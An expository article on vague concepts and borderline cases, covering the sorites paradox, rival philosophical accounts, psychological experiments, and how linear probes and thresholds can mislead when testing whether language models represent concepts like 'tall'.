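# Testing whether neural models represent vague concepts, and how probe thresholds can mislead

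## Vague concepts, borderline cases and linear probes

A vague concept has borderline cases and no agreed sharp boundary. "Tall", "bald", "warm" and "heap" are the usual examples, but many other ordinary words are vague too. Researchers want to know how neural networks that process language represent such concepts. A network's internal states might change gradually as the men described to it get taller, or they might jump at a particular height. To find out, researchers often fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal states. A probe for "tall" usually outputs yes or no, so it puts a boundary somewhere whether or not the network has one. Distinguishing the probe's boundary from any boundary in the network requires some philosophy and psychology of vagueness, and some basic facts about how probes work.

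### What makes a concept vague

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the standard example of a man 1.8 metres tall. He is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement or thought about the word would settle the matter. He is a borderline case, an item to which a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts about it. Height is the underlying scale of "tall", the measurable quantity on which the concept depends.

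The condition that the facts are known separates vagueness from ordinary ignorance. Suppose a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, which classes him as obese if it is over 30. If she is still in doubt, she can try a weight chart, then the ratio of fat to muscle. So far the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried. He is an absolute borderline case if no method could settle the question, and then the trouble seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in her instruments. A model that hesitates over "Is Tom tall?" because nobody has told it Tom's height lacks information, as the mother did before she calculated the index, so its hesitation has nothing to do with vagueness.

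Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which she meant. She cannot resolve the vagueness of the second meaning in the same way, since "child" does not literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just because she intends it to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classifies lexical vagueness as a kind of ambiguity in which the competing readings are very similar, such as the readings of "tall" as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Even on that view, a sentence that makes it obvious which sense of "child" the speaker has in mind does not settle whether borderline cases count as children.

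Of the concepts related to vagueness, generality is the easiest to confuse with it, because people call an answer "vague" when it is merely broad. "Child" is general because it covers both boys and girls. But a general term need not be vague, since "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

Many vague words also need a comparison class, the group against which a speaker judges an item. A man of 1.75 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) gives the example of a tall five-year-old, who is smaller than a short eighteen-year-old. Fixing the class moves the borderline region but doesn't remove it, since some jockeys are borderline cases of "tall for a jockey". An experimenter who doesn't specify the class therefore mixes uncertainty about which group is meant with vagueness within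 the group.

### The sorites argument

Vagueness is a problem for logic, and not just an untidiness of language, because of the sorites paradox. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and tradition credits it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. For "tall", with heights in millimetres, it goes like this:

1. A man of 2,000 mm is tall.
2. If a man of 2,000 mm is tall, then a man of 1,999 mm is tall.
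3. If a man of 1,999 mm is tall, then a man of 1,998 mm is tall.
4. And so on, with one premise for every millimetre, down to: if a man of 1,001 mm is tall, then a man of 1,000 mm is tall.
5. Therefore a man of 1,000 mm is tall.

The first premise is plainly true. Each of the thousand conditional premises also looks true, because one millimetre seems too little to make a tall man not tall. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance. The argument's only rule of inference is modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", yet its conclusion is absurd. We can also run the argument upwards, starting from a man of one metre, who is not tall, and adding a millimetre at a time to conclude that nobody is tall.

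If the conditionals are not all true, then in classical logic there is some height n such that a man of n mm is tall and a man of n − 1 mm is not. That is a sharp boundary, which "tall" seemed to lack. So a competent speaker apparently has to both draw a line in the series and avoid drawing one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions that a series must meet to support an argument of this form. The items must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring items must differ only slightly or not noticeably, and the word must be true of the first item and false of the last. Experimenters can build test material the same way, since such a series passes through the borderline region wherever that region lies.

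### Three accounts of a borderline case

Epistemicists hold that the sharp boundary exists but that we cannot find it. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, thinks that a whole community's use of "tall" fixes an exact height, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. One of the thousand conditionals is then false. Williamson explains why we cannot discover which one by appealing to a margin for error. I know that a man is tall only if men very slightly shorter are tall too, because otherwise I would be right by luck. Close to the boundary that margin is missing, so a borderline man is either tall or not, but nobody can know which. This account keeps classical logic and makes every statement about tallness true or false, but even its defenders admit that such a boundary is hard to believe in. Hartry Field points out that no rational man can fear that he has just crossed the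 threshold into being old, which would be odd if there were such a threshold.

On the supervaluationist account, the meaning of "tall" doesn't fix a single boundary but allows many ways of making the word precise, called admissible sharpenings. We could put the line at 1,780 mm or at 1,810 mm without misusing the word. A statement is true if it is true on all admissible sharpenings and false if it is false on all of them. "A man of 1.8 metres is tall" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "He is tall or he is not tall" is still true on all of them, which is how supervaluationists keep the laws of classical logic. But "there is a last tall height in the series" is also true on every sharpening, although no particular height is the last one on every sharpening. Supervaluationists reply that "tall" would have a sharp boundary only if there were such a height.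 Critics find it hard to understand how an existence claim can be true when it isn't true of any particular height.

The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee have shown how to get numbers out of this approach by taking the share of admissible sharpenings that make a statement true. In Hampton's example, the admissible lines for "tall" are spread evenly between 170 and 180 cm. A fifth of them fall below 172 cm, so the statement that a man of 172 cm is tall gets 0.2. Hampton objects that somebody has to say where the region of admissible lines begins and ends, which replaces one vague boundary with two. He sees a further problem with a concept like "fruit", which has no scale like height for ordering tomatoes and pumpkins.

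Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Similarly, a concept applies to an item to some degree, called the membership degree. Suppose, for simplicity, that the degree to which a man is tall falls evenly from 1 at 2,000 mm to 0 at 1,000 mm. Each 1 mm step in the sorites then lowers the degree by 0.001. Under a rule due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional whose second half is 0.001 less true than its first half is true to degree 0.999. So every premise is almost perfectly true, but a thousand small losses add up to a false conclusion. I think most people find this explanation natural when they first meet it.

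One objection to degrees of truth is that if Donald is bald to degree 0.5, the usual rules also give "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" a value of 0.5, which seems far too high for a contradiction. It is also unclear what could justify a value of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton answers that the same complaint would have applied to temperature before anyone had built a thermometer. A scale of exact degrees also has exact lines of its own, such as the line between the completely tall and the almost completely tall. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, about which the philosopher Mark Sainsbury wrote that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

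### What people do with borderline items

Psychologists and linguists have studied vagueness by collecting people's answers. In the early 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels, many with features of both a cup and a bowl, and asked them to name each one. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, reproduces two of his results. The choice between "cup" and "bowl" varied with the vessel's relative diameter and with its contents. People leaned towards "bowl" when the vessel held food, so the same shape could fall on either side of the boundary depending on the context.

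Labov's drawings show that people disagree over names, but they leave open whether each person has a firm boundary of their own. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested this by asking the same people twice. In two separate sessions, 30 Princeton students judged whether the item belonged to the category in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on highly typical items (a chair as furniture) and unrelated ones (a cucumber as furniture). On items in between, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often contradicted themselves. *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, an essay that quotes a later summary of the experiment, reports that students changed 22% of their answers for intermediate items, against under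 3% for the best examples and the clear non-members.

The missing fact was not about bookends. Nothing about bookends had changed between the sessions, so a student with a fixed private boundary should have given the same answer both times, apart from slips. Students rarely changed their answers on clear items, which suggests that slips were rare.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, later reanalysed 482 of the pairs. The share of yes answers rose with rated typicality along an S-shaped curve, and the two measures correlated at 0.89. For 324 of the pairs, the share lay between 5% and 95%. The experimenters chose the items, so this does not mean that two thirds of all such questions are borderline. How much an item resembles the typical member is a good guide to whether people will include it, but the two can differ. People said yes less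 often than typicality would predict when asked whether whales, porpoises and seals are fish, and more often when asked whether tomatoes and olives are fruit.

The share of yes answers can't be read as a degree of membership, because different patterns of belief can produce the same share. If 60% of people say chess is a sport, everyone asked might be undecided and say yes six times out of ten, or 60% might firmly believe it and the rest firmly deny it. Hampton notes that the Princeton students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other, which suggests a mixture of the two. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, repeated the two-session design with 60 students and 132 pairs and again found frequent inconsistency. Using a statistical model, they attributed several of the inconsistencies to students who had adopted a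 different criterion for membership the second time.

Yes-or-no judgments can produce a smooth response curve even if each one uses a sharp threshold, as long as the threshold shifts between judgments. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the threshold for "tall" follows a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The share of yes answers is then about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. We therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether any single judgment was a matter of degree.

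### Hidden states and linear probes

Researchers can examine the computation behind a neural network's answers as well as the answers themselves. A network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, h. A large language model computes a hidden state with thousands of entries for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which layer and token to examine.

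Linear probes rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence for and against this assumption in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Other researchers have found directions for the latitude and longitude of places and for the release dates of books, which vary by degree, much like height. But they have also found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture.

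To train a probe, a researcher first collects examples that fall under the concept and examples that do not. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure for the concept of stripes: run images with and without stripes through the network, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The network itself does not change. The classifier computes

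score = w·h + b

where w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The vector w is the probe direction. It determines which hidden states score higher than which others. Adding b raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

To turn the score s into a number between 0 and 1, most probes use the logistic function:

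p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a p of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to bring p as close as possible to 1 on examples labelled "yes" and to 0 on examples labelled "no", so p estimates the probability of the label "yes". The logistic function makes p rise smoothly from 0 to 1 whatever the network contains, so p's resemblance to a membership degree isn't evidence that the network represents one.

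The researcher still needs a threshold to reach a verdict, which is the score at which the verdict changes from no to yes. The usual threshold is a score of 0, or p = 0.5, but the researcher can choose another. A doctor screening for a dangerous disease, for example, would sensibly use a lower one. Raising the probe's bias term b by 1.5 has the same effect on the verdicts as lowering the threshold by 1.5.

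In a toy example, the hidden states have two entries, the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −3, and the labels come from a rater who had to answer yes or no to "Is this man tall?"

| Height | Hidden state | Score | p | Label | Verdict at threshold 0 | Verdict at threshold −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 cm | (0, 1) | −4 | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| 170 cm | (1, 2) | −3 | 0.05 | no | no | no |
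| 175 cm | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | no | no | no |
| 180 cm | (2, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | yes | no | yes |
| 185 cm | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 | yes | yes | yes |
| 190 cm | (4, 2) | 3 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the probe classifies five of the six men correctly and gets the 180 cm man wrong. At −1.5 it classifies all six correctly, even though the network and the probe direction are unchanged. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of each label. If 90 out of 100 men are labelled "no", a probe that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate.

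AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. The three positive and three negative items in the table make nine pairs. The positive item scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. A probe that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5. Swapping the labels of the 175 cm and 180 cm men would leave the positive item scoring higher in eight pairs, and the AUROC would drop to 0.89.

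A good result on either measure doesn't show that the labels divide cases the way the network does. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black" against "white" pieces reached only 62–75%, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Nor does a good result show that the network uses what the probe finds. Lee, Lanza and Wermter caution that because the researcher trains the probe separately, it may have picked up a correlation that the network doesn't use.

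Borderline items add another difficulty, because an arbitrary label on one of them can determine which threshold looks correct. Suppose the rater in the example had said no to the man of 180 cm, which would have been just as reasonable. The AUROC would still be 1, because the two remaining positive items would score higher than all four negative ones. But a threshold of 0 would now make no errors, and a threshold of −1.5 would make one.

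## What it would mean for a model to represent a vague concept

A researcher who reports that a language model represents "tall" by degrees may have found only a number in its hidden states that rises with the height of the man in the prompt. Several different arrangements inside the model could produce such a number, including one that involves only height. The word "representation" does little to distinguish them because people in machine learning often use it for any internal state of a network, as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In that sense, every hidden state is a representation, and a "graded" one is just a state whose numbers vary. A more useful claim would specify what the state tracks and whether the rest of the network depends on it.

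### Five hypotheses about "tall"

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "Tom is an adult man. He is N cm tall" for values of N from 160 to 200, and extracts one number from the hidden state each time.

The number might simply track height. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) mentions thermometers as an example of things that carry information. A thermometer's reading rises steadily with temperature, but nothing in it corresponds to "warm". A state that tracked only height would change as much between 195 and 200 cm as between 175 and 180 cm, and it would stay the same if the prompt described Tom as a basketball player.

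The number might instead track the degree to which someone counts as "tall", which depends on the comparison class as well as on height. It would stay near 0 for short men, rise through the borderline region and level off near 1, so going from 195 to 200 cm would hardly change it. Describing Tom as a basketball player would lower it.

Uncertainty about the verdict is harder to recognise because it can take two forms. The model's probability for the verdict "tall" would rise with height along an S-shaped curve, as a membership degree would. The amount of uncertainty would rise and then fall, peaking where "tall" and "not tall" are equally likely. Both curves would shift with the comparison class.

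A distinct state for "neither" would also appear only at middling heights, which would also depend on the class. But it would mark the men in the middle as a separate group and be equally strong across that group.

Finally, the model might encode a crisp category. The number would then jump at one height and stay constant below and above it. Where the jump occurs can still depend on the class, with a greater height for basketball players.

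The invented numbers below show the differences. The membership degree for an adult man of height h cm is 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 180)/3)), and for basketball players 200 replaces 180. The uncertainty row gives the entropy, in bits, of a verdict whose probability follows the same curve. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The crisp boundary is 178 cm for men in general and 198 cm for basketball players.

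| What the state encodes | 160 cm | 170 cm | 180 cm | 190 cm | 200 cm | 180 cm, basketball player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Membership degree | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the verdict | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Neither" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisp category | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Within one comparison class, height and membership degree rank men in the same order, so AUROC can distinguish the two only if the data mix classes. For example, a 190 cm basketball player is taller than a 175 cm jockey but has a lower degree of tallness for his class, so height and membership degree rank these two men in opposite orders.

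A network may also fit more than one row, for example by computing height in an early layer and a membership degree in a later one. It can also give graded answers without computing a membership degree anywhere. *Vague judgment* (Égré, 2017) models people's use of "tall" as a comparison between a noisy impression of magnitude and a subjective criterion. The noise makes the verdicts graded, as a shifting threshold would. The paper treats "clearly tall" as a shift in the criterion. If the impression has a standard deviation of 4 cm, raising the criterion from 180 to 188 cm lowers a 184 cm man's chance of meeting it from about 84% to 16%.

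The thresholds people report for themselves also average out to a smooth curve. In *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024) asked 98 English speakers to judge heights, ages, speeds and temperatures, sometimes with a slider and sometimes with "true" or "false". The participants also reported the lowest value at which each adjective applied and the values they found typical of it. To predict the curve for "tall", the researchers drew one reported threshold at random, scored each height 1 if it reached that threshold and 0 otherwise, and averaged 10,000 such draws. They built a rival curve from the typical values, scoring a height 1 if it was closer to a randomly drawn "tall" value than to a randomly drawn "short" one.

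Each draw divided the heights sharply, yet both methods gave graded curves close to the participants' judgments. Thresholds did slightly better, but Johnson and colleagues relied on descriptive statistics and visual inspection, so the small difference is weak evidence in favor of thresholds. Similarly, a network could produce a smooth curve when averaged over many prompts even if it drew a sharp boundary for each prompt, in a slightly different place each time.

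### Vagueness and missing information

The membership and uncertainty hypotheses both allow an S-shaped curve, so we can't separate them by varying height alone. It helps to also vary what the prompt reveals about Tom's height.

| | Tom is a clear case, whichever height he has | Tom is a borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Height known | "Tom is 200 cm tall." | "Tom is 180 cm tall." |
| Height unknown | "Tom is either 160 or 200 cm tall." | "Tom is between 178 and 182 cm tall." |

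If we know only that Tom is either 160 or 200 cm tall, measuring him will settle whether he counts as tall. If we already know he is 180 cm and the prompt has fixed the comparison class, there is nothing more to find out that would settle it.

A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 both for the man who is 180 cm tall and for the man who is either 160 or 200 cm tall. A membership reading might also be 0.5 for both, since the average of 0 and 1 is 0.5. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by adding the man's exact height to each prompt. Adding "Tom turns out to be 200 cm tall" should remove the uncertainty in the second case, but repeating that Tom is 180 cm tall should change nothing in the first. A state for "neither" should be active for the 180 cm prompt, with or without the repetition, and inactive for both prompts in the second case. A general-purpose state for uncertainty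 should be active for every prompt except the one that says Tom is 200 cm tall.

An epistemicist believes that "tall" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, and so would also attribute our uncertainty about the 180 cm man to ignorance. The test still distinguishes not knowing his height from not knowing where the boundary lies.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer has argued that uncertainty about borderline cases combines differently from uncertainty about unknown facts. Suppose Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, and we are half-confident of each. If age and baldness were independent, ordinary probability would give "Donald is old and bald" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Schiffer thinks we should stay at 0.5, because adding a second borderline claim gives us no reason to be less confident. The usual rule for degrees of truth gives the same result, since it assigns "A and B" the value of whichever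 part is less true. But adding "and has an even number of hairs" should lower our confidence, because that claim is precise and we haven't counted.

This suggests an experiment on models in which the researcher describes two men. The first is borderline tall and borderline bald. The second is either clearly tall or clearly not, and either clearly bald or clearly not, but the model isn't told which. If a reading drops towards 0.25 for the conjunction for both men, it behaves like a probability. If it drops only for the second man, it behaves more like a membership degree for the first. The second man is also a control, because a model that gets his conjunction wrong is bad at combining probabilities, and we can learn little from its answer about the first man.

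### The argument from determinism

There is a short argument that a neural network can't have a vague concept at all:

1. A network is deterministic, so it computes the same output whenever it receives the same prompt.
2. Present it with a series of men from 2,000 mm down to 1,000 mm. It answers "yes" to "Is this man tall?" for the first and "no" for the last.
3. So there is a last man in the series whom it calls tall.
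4. So its concept "tall" has a sharp boundary at that man's height.

The argument's first step is nearly right. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step then selects a token with a relatively high probability. Each new conversation starts from the same internal state, so the same prompt produces the same probabilities if the hardware does the arithmetic identically, but the selected token can still differ. The argument therefore needs a threshold supplied by the researcher, such as counting the answer as yes if "yes" is more probable than "no".

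With such a rule, the third step follows, because any finite series that contains a "yes" has a last "yes". But the answers may switch more than once. A model might answer "yes" at 1,810 mm, "no" at 1,800 mm, "yes" at 1,790 mm and "no" at every height below that. The last man it calls tall is then shorter than a man for whom it answered "no", so his height is a poor candidate for a boundary.

The last step is the weakest. A deterministic function can be smooth, as the logistic function is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.503 for a man of 1,800 mm and 0.498 for a man of 1,799 mm. The answer switches between the two heights, but the model's output barely changes, and no more than it does between neighbouring pairs. A crisp category would require something in the network to change much more at that point than elsewhere.

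The switch point also moves with the prompt. The same model might switch at 179 cm for "Is Tom tall?", at 183 cm for "Would you describe Tom as a tall man?" and at 186 cm after a sentence about Tom's brother, who plays basketball. Each prompt has its own exact switch point, and the argument is no reason to treat any one of them as the boundary of the concept. A defender could propose a majority vote over a thousand wordings, but the exact height at which the vote switched would depend on the wordings and weights the researcher chose. The strength of this objection depends on the model. If a model's switch point stayed within a millimetre across every wording we tried, with the comparison class held fixed, a crisp category would become the natural explanation.

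The argument faces a further problem when applied to people. Someone who walks along a line of men from the tallest to the shortest, and has to say "tall" or "not tall" about each, must also switch somewhere. But we don't conclude that her concept has a boundary at that man, particularly if she switches at a different one tomorrow. We'd have no more reason to conclude this if her brain were deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from the philosopher Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers do draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, but we can't tell them apart from other speakers by forcing everyone to answer.

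Even an epistemicist should reject the inference. If the whole community's usage fixes the boundary, as Williamson holds, a single speaker's or network's switch point could be several centimetres away from it.

### Adding a "borderline" label

Allowing a third answer replaces the switch point that forced answers create with two new ones. Suppose raters label men under 176 cm "not tall", men over 184 cm "tall" and everyone in between "borderline". The lines at 176 and 184 cm are no easier to believe in than a single line between "tall" and "not tall", since one millimetre also seems too little to turn a borderline man into a tall one.

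But "borderline" is vague too. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, and we are just as unsure when twilight begins. This is higher-order vagueness, which also troubles degree theorists. We could add a label for men between "borderline" and "tall" and another for men between "borderline" and "not tall", which would give five groups and four lines. *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien, 2013) quotes Mark Sainsbury's general rule that n rounds of adding labels produce 2^n lines and 2^n + 1 groups, so ten rounds would produce 1,024 lines.

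Those who doubt that higher-order vagueness exists point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "know" several times in a row because the result is confusing, even though it is meaningful.

Bobzien argues that the objections to higher-order vagueness confuse two everyday uses of "borderline". The first is for sorting, as when someone putting colour patches into a blue box and a green box finds a patch that fits neither and fetches a third box. The second expresses an inability to tell, as in "This patch is borderline blue; one really can't say whether it's blue." In this second use, every borderline case of "blue" is also a borderline case of "not blue". Bobzien thinks that only the second use fits the sorites paradox, because the series runs from tall men to men who are not tall, with no third category between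 them.

These two uses match two of the hypotheses about networks. A state for "neither" resembles the third box, and a state of uncertainty resembles the inability to tell. Offering a model the answer "borderline" may therefore elicit something different from offering it "can't tell". A model that uses the word "borderline" may also still have a concept of "tall" with sharp boundaries, because it may have learned to sort men into three groups separated by two sharp boundaries.

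### When a hidden state counts as a representation

The hypotheses concern what a state tracks, but a state can track something that plays no part in what the network does. Harding therefore sets three criteria for the pattern of hidden states that a task's inputs produce. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if a hidden state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

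For "tall", information is cheap. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that two variables carry about each other as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know Y. Suppose raters always call 40% of men tall, never call another 40% tall, and split evenly over each of the remaining 20%. Before we learn a man's height, a rater's verdict on him has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards the average is 0.2 bits, all of it from the borderline men. Height therefore carries 0.8 bits about the verdict, and so does any hidden state that records height exactly, even if nothing in the network has to do with being tall. A successful probe for "tall" may have found only this.

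Yetman argues that a state can carry information about something without representing it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map to find out about ink, so it doesn't represent the ink. Yetman therefore adds three conditions to carrying information. The system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. The four conditions together are enough for representation, though Yetman doesn't claim that all four are necessary.

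The causal conditions can distinguish a representation of "tall" from one of height. Suppose a researcher shifts the hidden state along the probe direction and then asks the model "Is Tom tall?" and "How many centimetres tall is Tom?" If both answers change, the direction probably encodes height. If only the first changes, the network has something closer to a verdict or a membership degree. If neither changes, the probe has found information that this part of the network doesn't use to answer either question.

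It is harder to say what would count as misrepresenting a vague concept. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. That would clearly be an error, since everyone agrees that "waltzes" is a noun here. A state that marked a 160 cm man as tall for an adult man would be just as clearly wrong. But it is unclear what would count as an error about a man of 180 cm.

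Harding's framework assigns each input a "true label distribution", a probability for each possible label. A researcher who labels the man of 180 cm "tall" with probability 1 has assumed a crisp category. Adding a third label assumes a state for "neither". If the researcher splits the probability evenly between "tall" and "not tall", the numbers could represent either degrees of membership or uncertainty. The choice of labels therefore assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. To test for degrees of membership, a researcher could instead check whether the readings are in the right order. For example, a man of 178 cm should not get a higher reading than a man of 182 cm in the same class.

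Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion because a system's success or failure depends on how it uses its representations as well as on their accuracy. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with a map that is right only about the highways as with a fully accurate one. Similarly, a model could handle every clear case of "tall" correctly while its states for borderline men were arbitrary. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any point in the city to any other. On this view, a state that affected the model's answer to "Is Tom tall?" but not how it described Tom in its own words would be a doubtful representation of tallness.

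Some criteria exclude vague concepts. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, built tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and applied them to networks that classify images. One test checks whether different instances of a concept count as the same type of thing. It requires a procedure that maps hidden states into a discrete space, and the function that checks for a concept returns only true or false. This is reasonable for their synthetic images because the researchers define the features. But for a man of 180 cm, the function would still have to return true or false, so the network would appear to have a sharp category whatever its states were like. A version for vague concepts could return a number and require the same procedure to produce it for every man in the class.

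Herrmann and Levinstein ask a slightly different question: when does a state count as a belief? Their four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and each is a matter of degree. Use is close to Harding's criterion of the same name. Uniformity means that one method of decoding works across different subjects. A direction for "tall" that worked for men but failed for trees and buildings would not be very uniform, though it might still represent "tall for a man".

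Coherence requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. The degrees of belief that Tom is tall and that he is not tall should add up to 1, and the degree of belief that he is both should be 0. This test is wrong for membership degrees, because degree theories let a contradiction about a borderline man be half true. A state that accurately tracked membership would therefore fail it. That failure would help distinguish membership from belief, as long as the state behaved coherently on precise claims such as "Tom is over 180 cm tall".

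Herrmann and Levinstein point out that testing a probe's accuracy requires claims whose truth is well settled, and that many other properties coincide with truth on those claims. They cite earlier probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. The training data had contained no negated sentences, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added them, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. For "tall", the well-settled claims are about men of 160 or 200 cm. "Over 170 cm", "over 180 cm", "over 190 cm" and a membership degree cut off at 0.5 all coincide with "tall" for those men. A probe can therefore classify every clear case correctly without giving any evidence about the heights in between.

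## Building borderline test items, and what models' answers show

Testing how a model handles a vague concept requires borderline items, because clear cases are consistent with almost any boundary. Researchers have looked for such items by stepping along a scale, collecting questions on which people disagree, and asking the same person a question twice. Each method can miss borderline items or include items that aren't borderline. The model's answers also need interpreting, since an output of 0.5 may have little to do with whether the concept half applies.

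### Evenly spaced series

A researcher builds a series for "tall" by writing the same sentence many times, changing only a man's height in equal steps from clearly short to clearly tall. As with a sorites series, she doesn't need to know in advance where the borderline region lies.

A researcher can't tell from a series of heights alone which items are borderline. Suppose the borderline cases are men between 1,760 and 1,840 mm. In a series from 1,000 to 2,000 mm, they make up only about 8% of the items, so a model could score very well overall even if it classified them at random. With steps of 150 mm, the series would go from 1,750 to 1,900 mm and include none of them.

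The method also needs an underlying scale, which "furniture" and "clothing" don't obviously have. For concepts like these, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses 449 items in 18 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment. For example, a dress is typical clothing, and a band-aid is less typical.

A researcher could instead ask whether the model accepts the premises of the sorites argument, such as "If a man of 1,800 mm is tall, then a man of 1,799 mm is tall." But Huang, who studied how people use vague predicates in ordinary categorisation tasks, argues that people are not consistently susceptible to sorites reasoning when they use them. A model that rejects a premise may therefore be responding much as people do in those tasks. The model's answers about whether particular men are tall are easier to compare with people's.

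Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, applied the method to temperature. They used a version of RoBERTa-large that was first trained to predict missing words in 160 GB of text, then trained further on natural language inference. In that task, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

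The premises gave a temperature, as in "It is 70 degrees in the living room." The hypotheses described the same place as "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" or "hot". Misra and Rayz went up one degree at a time, from −50 to 122 in Fahrenheit and again with no unit, and from −50 to 50 in Celsius. They also varied the location, with six options including none, which made 13,410 pairs of sentences in all. For each pair they recorded an entailment score, the probability that the model assigned to the label "entailment". These are the scores for two of the premises, both without a unit:

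| Word in the hypothesis | 0 degrees in the bedroom | 70 degrees in the living room |
|---|---|---|
| freezing | 0.956 | under 0.001 |
| cold | 0.961 | 0.002 |
| cool | 0.962 | 0.928 |
| warm | 0.009 | 0.902 |
| hot | 0.004 | 0.713 |

The scores mostly moved in the right direction, with high temperatures favouring "warm" and "hot" over the other three words. Misra and Rayz then compared the curves with a proposal from Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees. Zadeh proposed that "very" squares a membership degree, so a room that is warm to degree 0.8 is very warm to degree 0.64. Misra and Rayz tried 100 exponents between 1 and 8 to see which power of the "warm" score came closest to the "hot" score. The best exponent was close to 2 in all three unit conditions, though Fahrenheit deviated the most, so "hot" behaved roughly like "very warm". The words for cold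 showed no such pattern.

A fit like this is easy to get because squaring an S-shaped curve mainly shifts it to the right. A logistic curve reaches 0.5 at a score of 0, and its square reaches 0.5 at a score of about 0.9. An exponent near 2 may mean only that the model applies "hot" at somewhat higher temperatures than "warm". The exponent also describes the whole temperature range, not each temperature. For the premises in the table, turning the "warm" score into the "hot" score takes an exponent of about 1.2 at 0 degrees and about 3.3 at 70 degrees.

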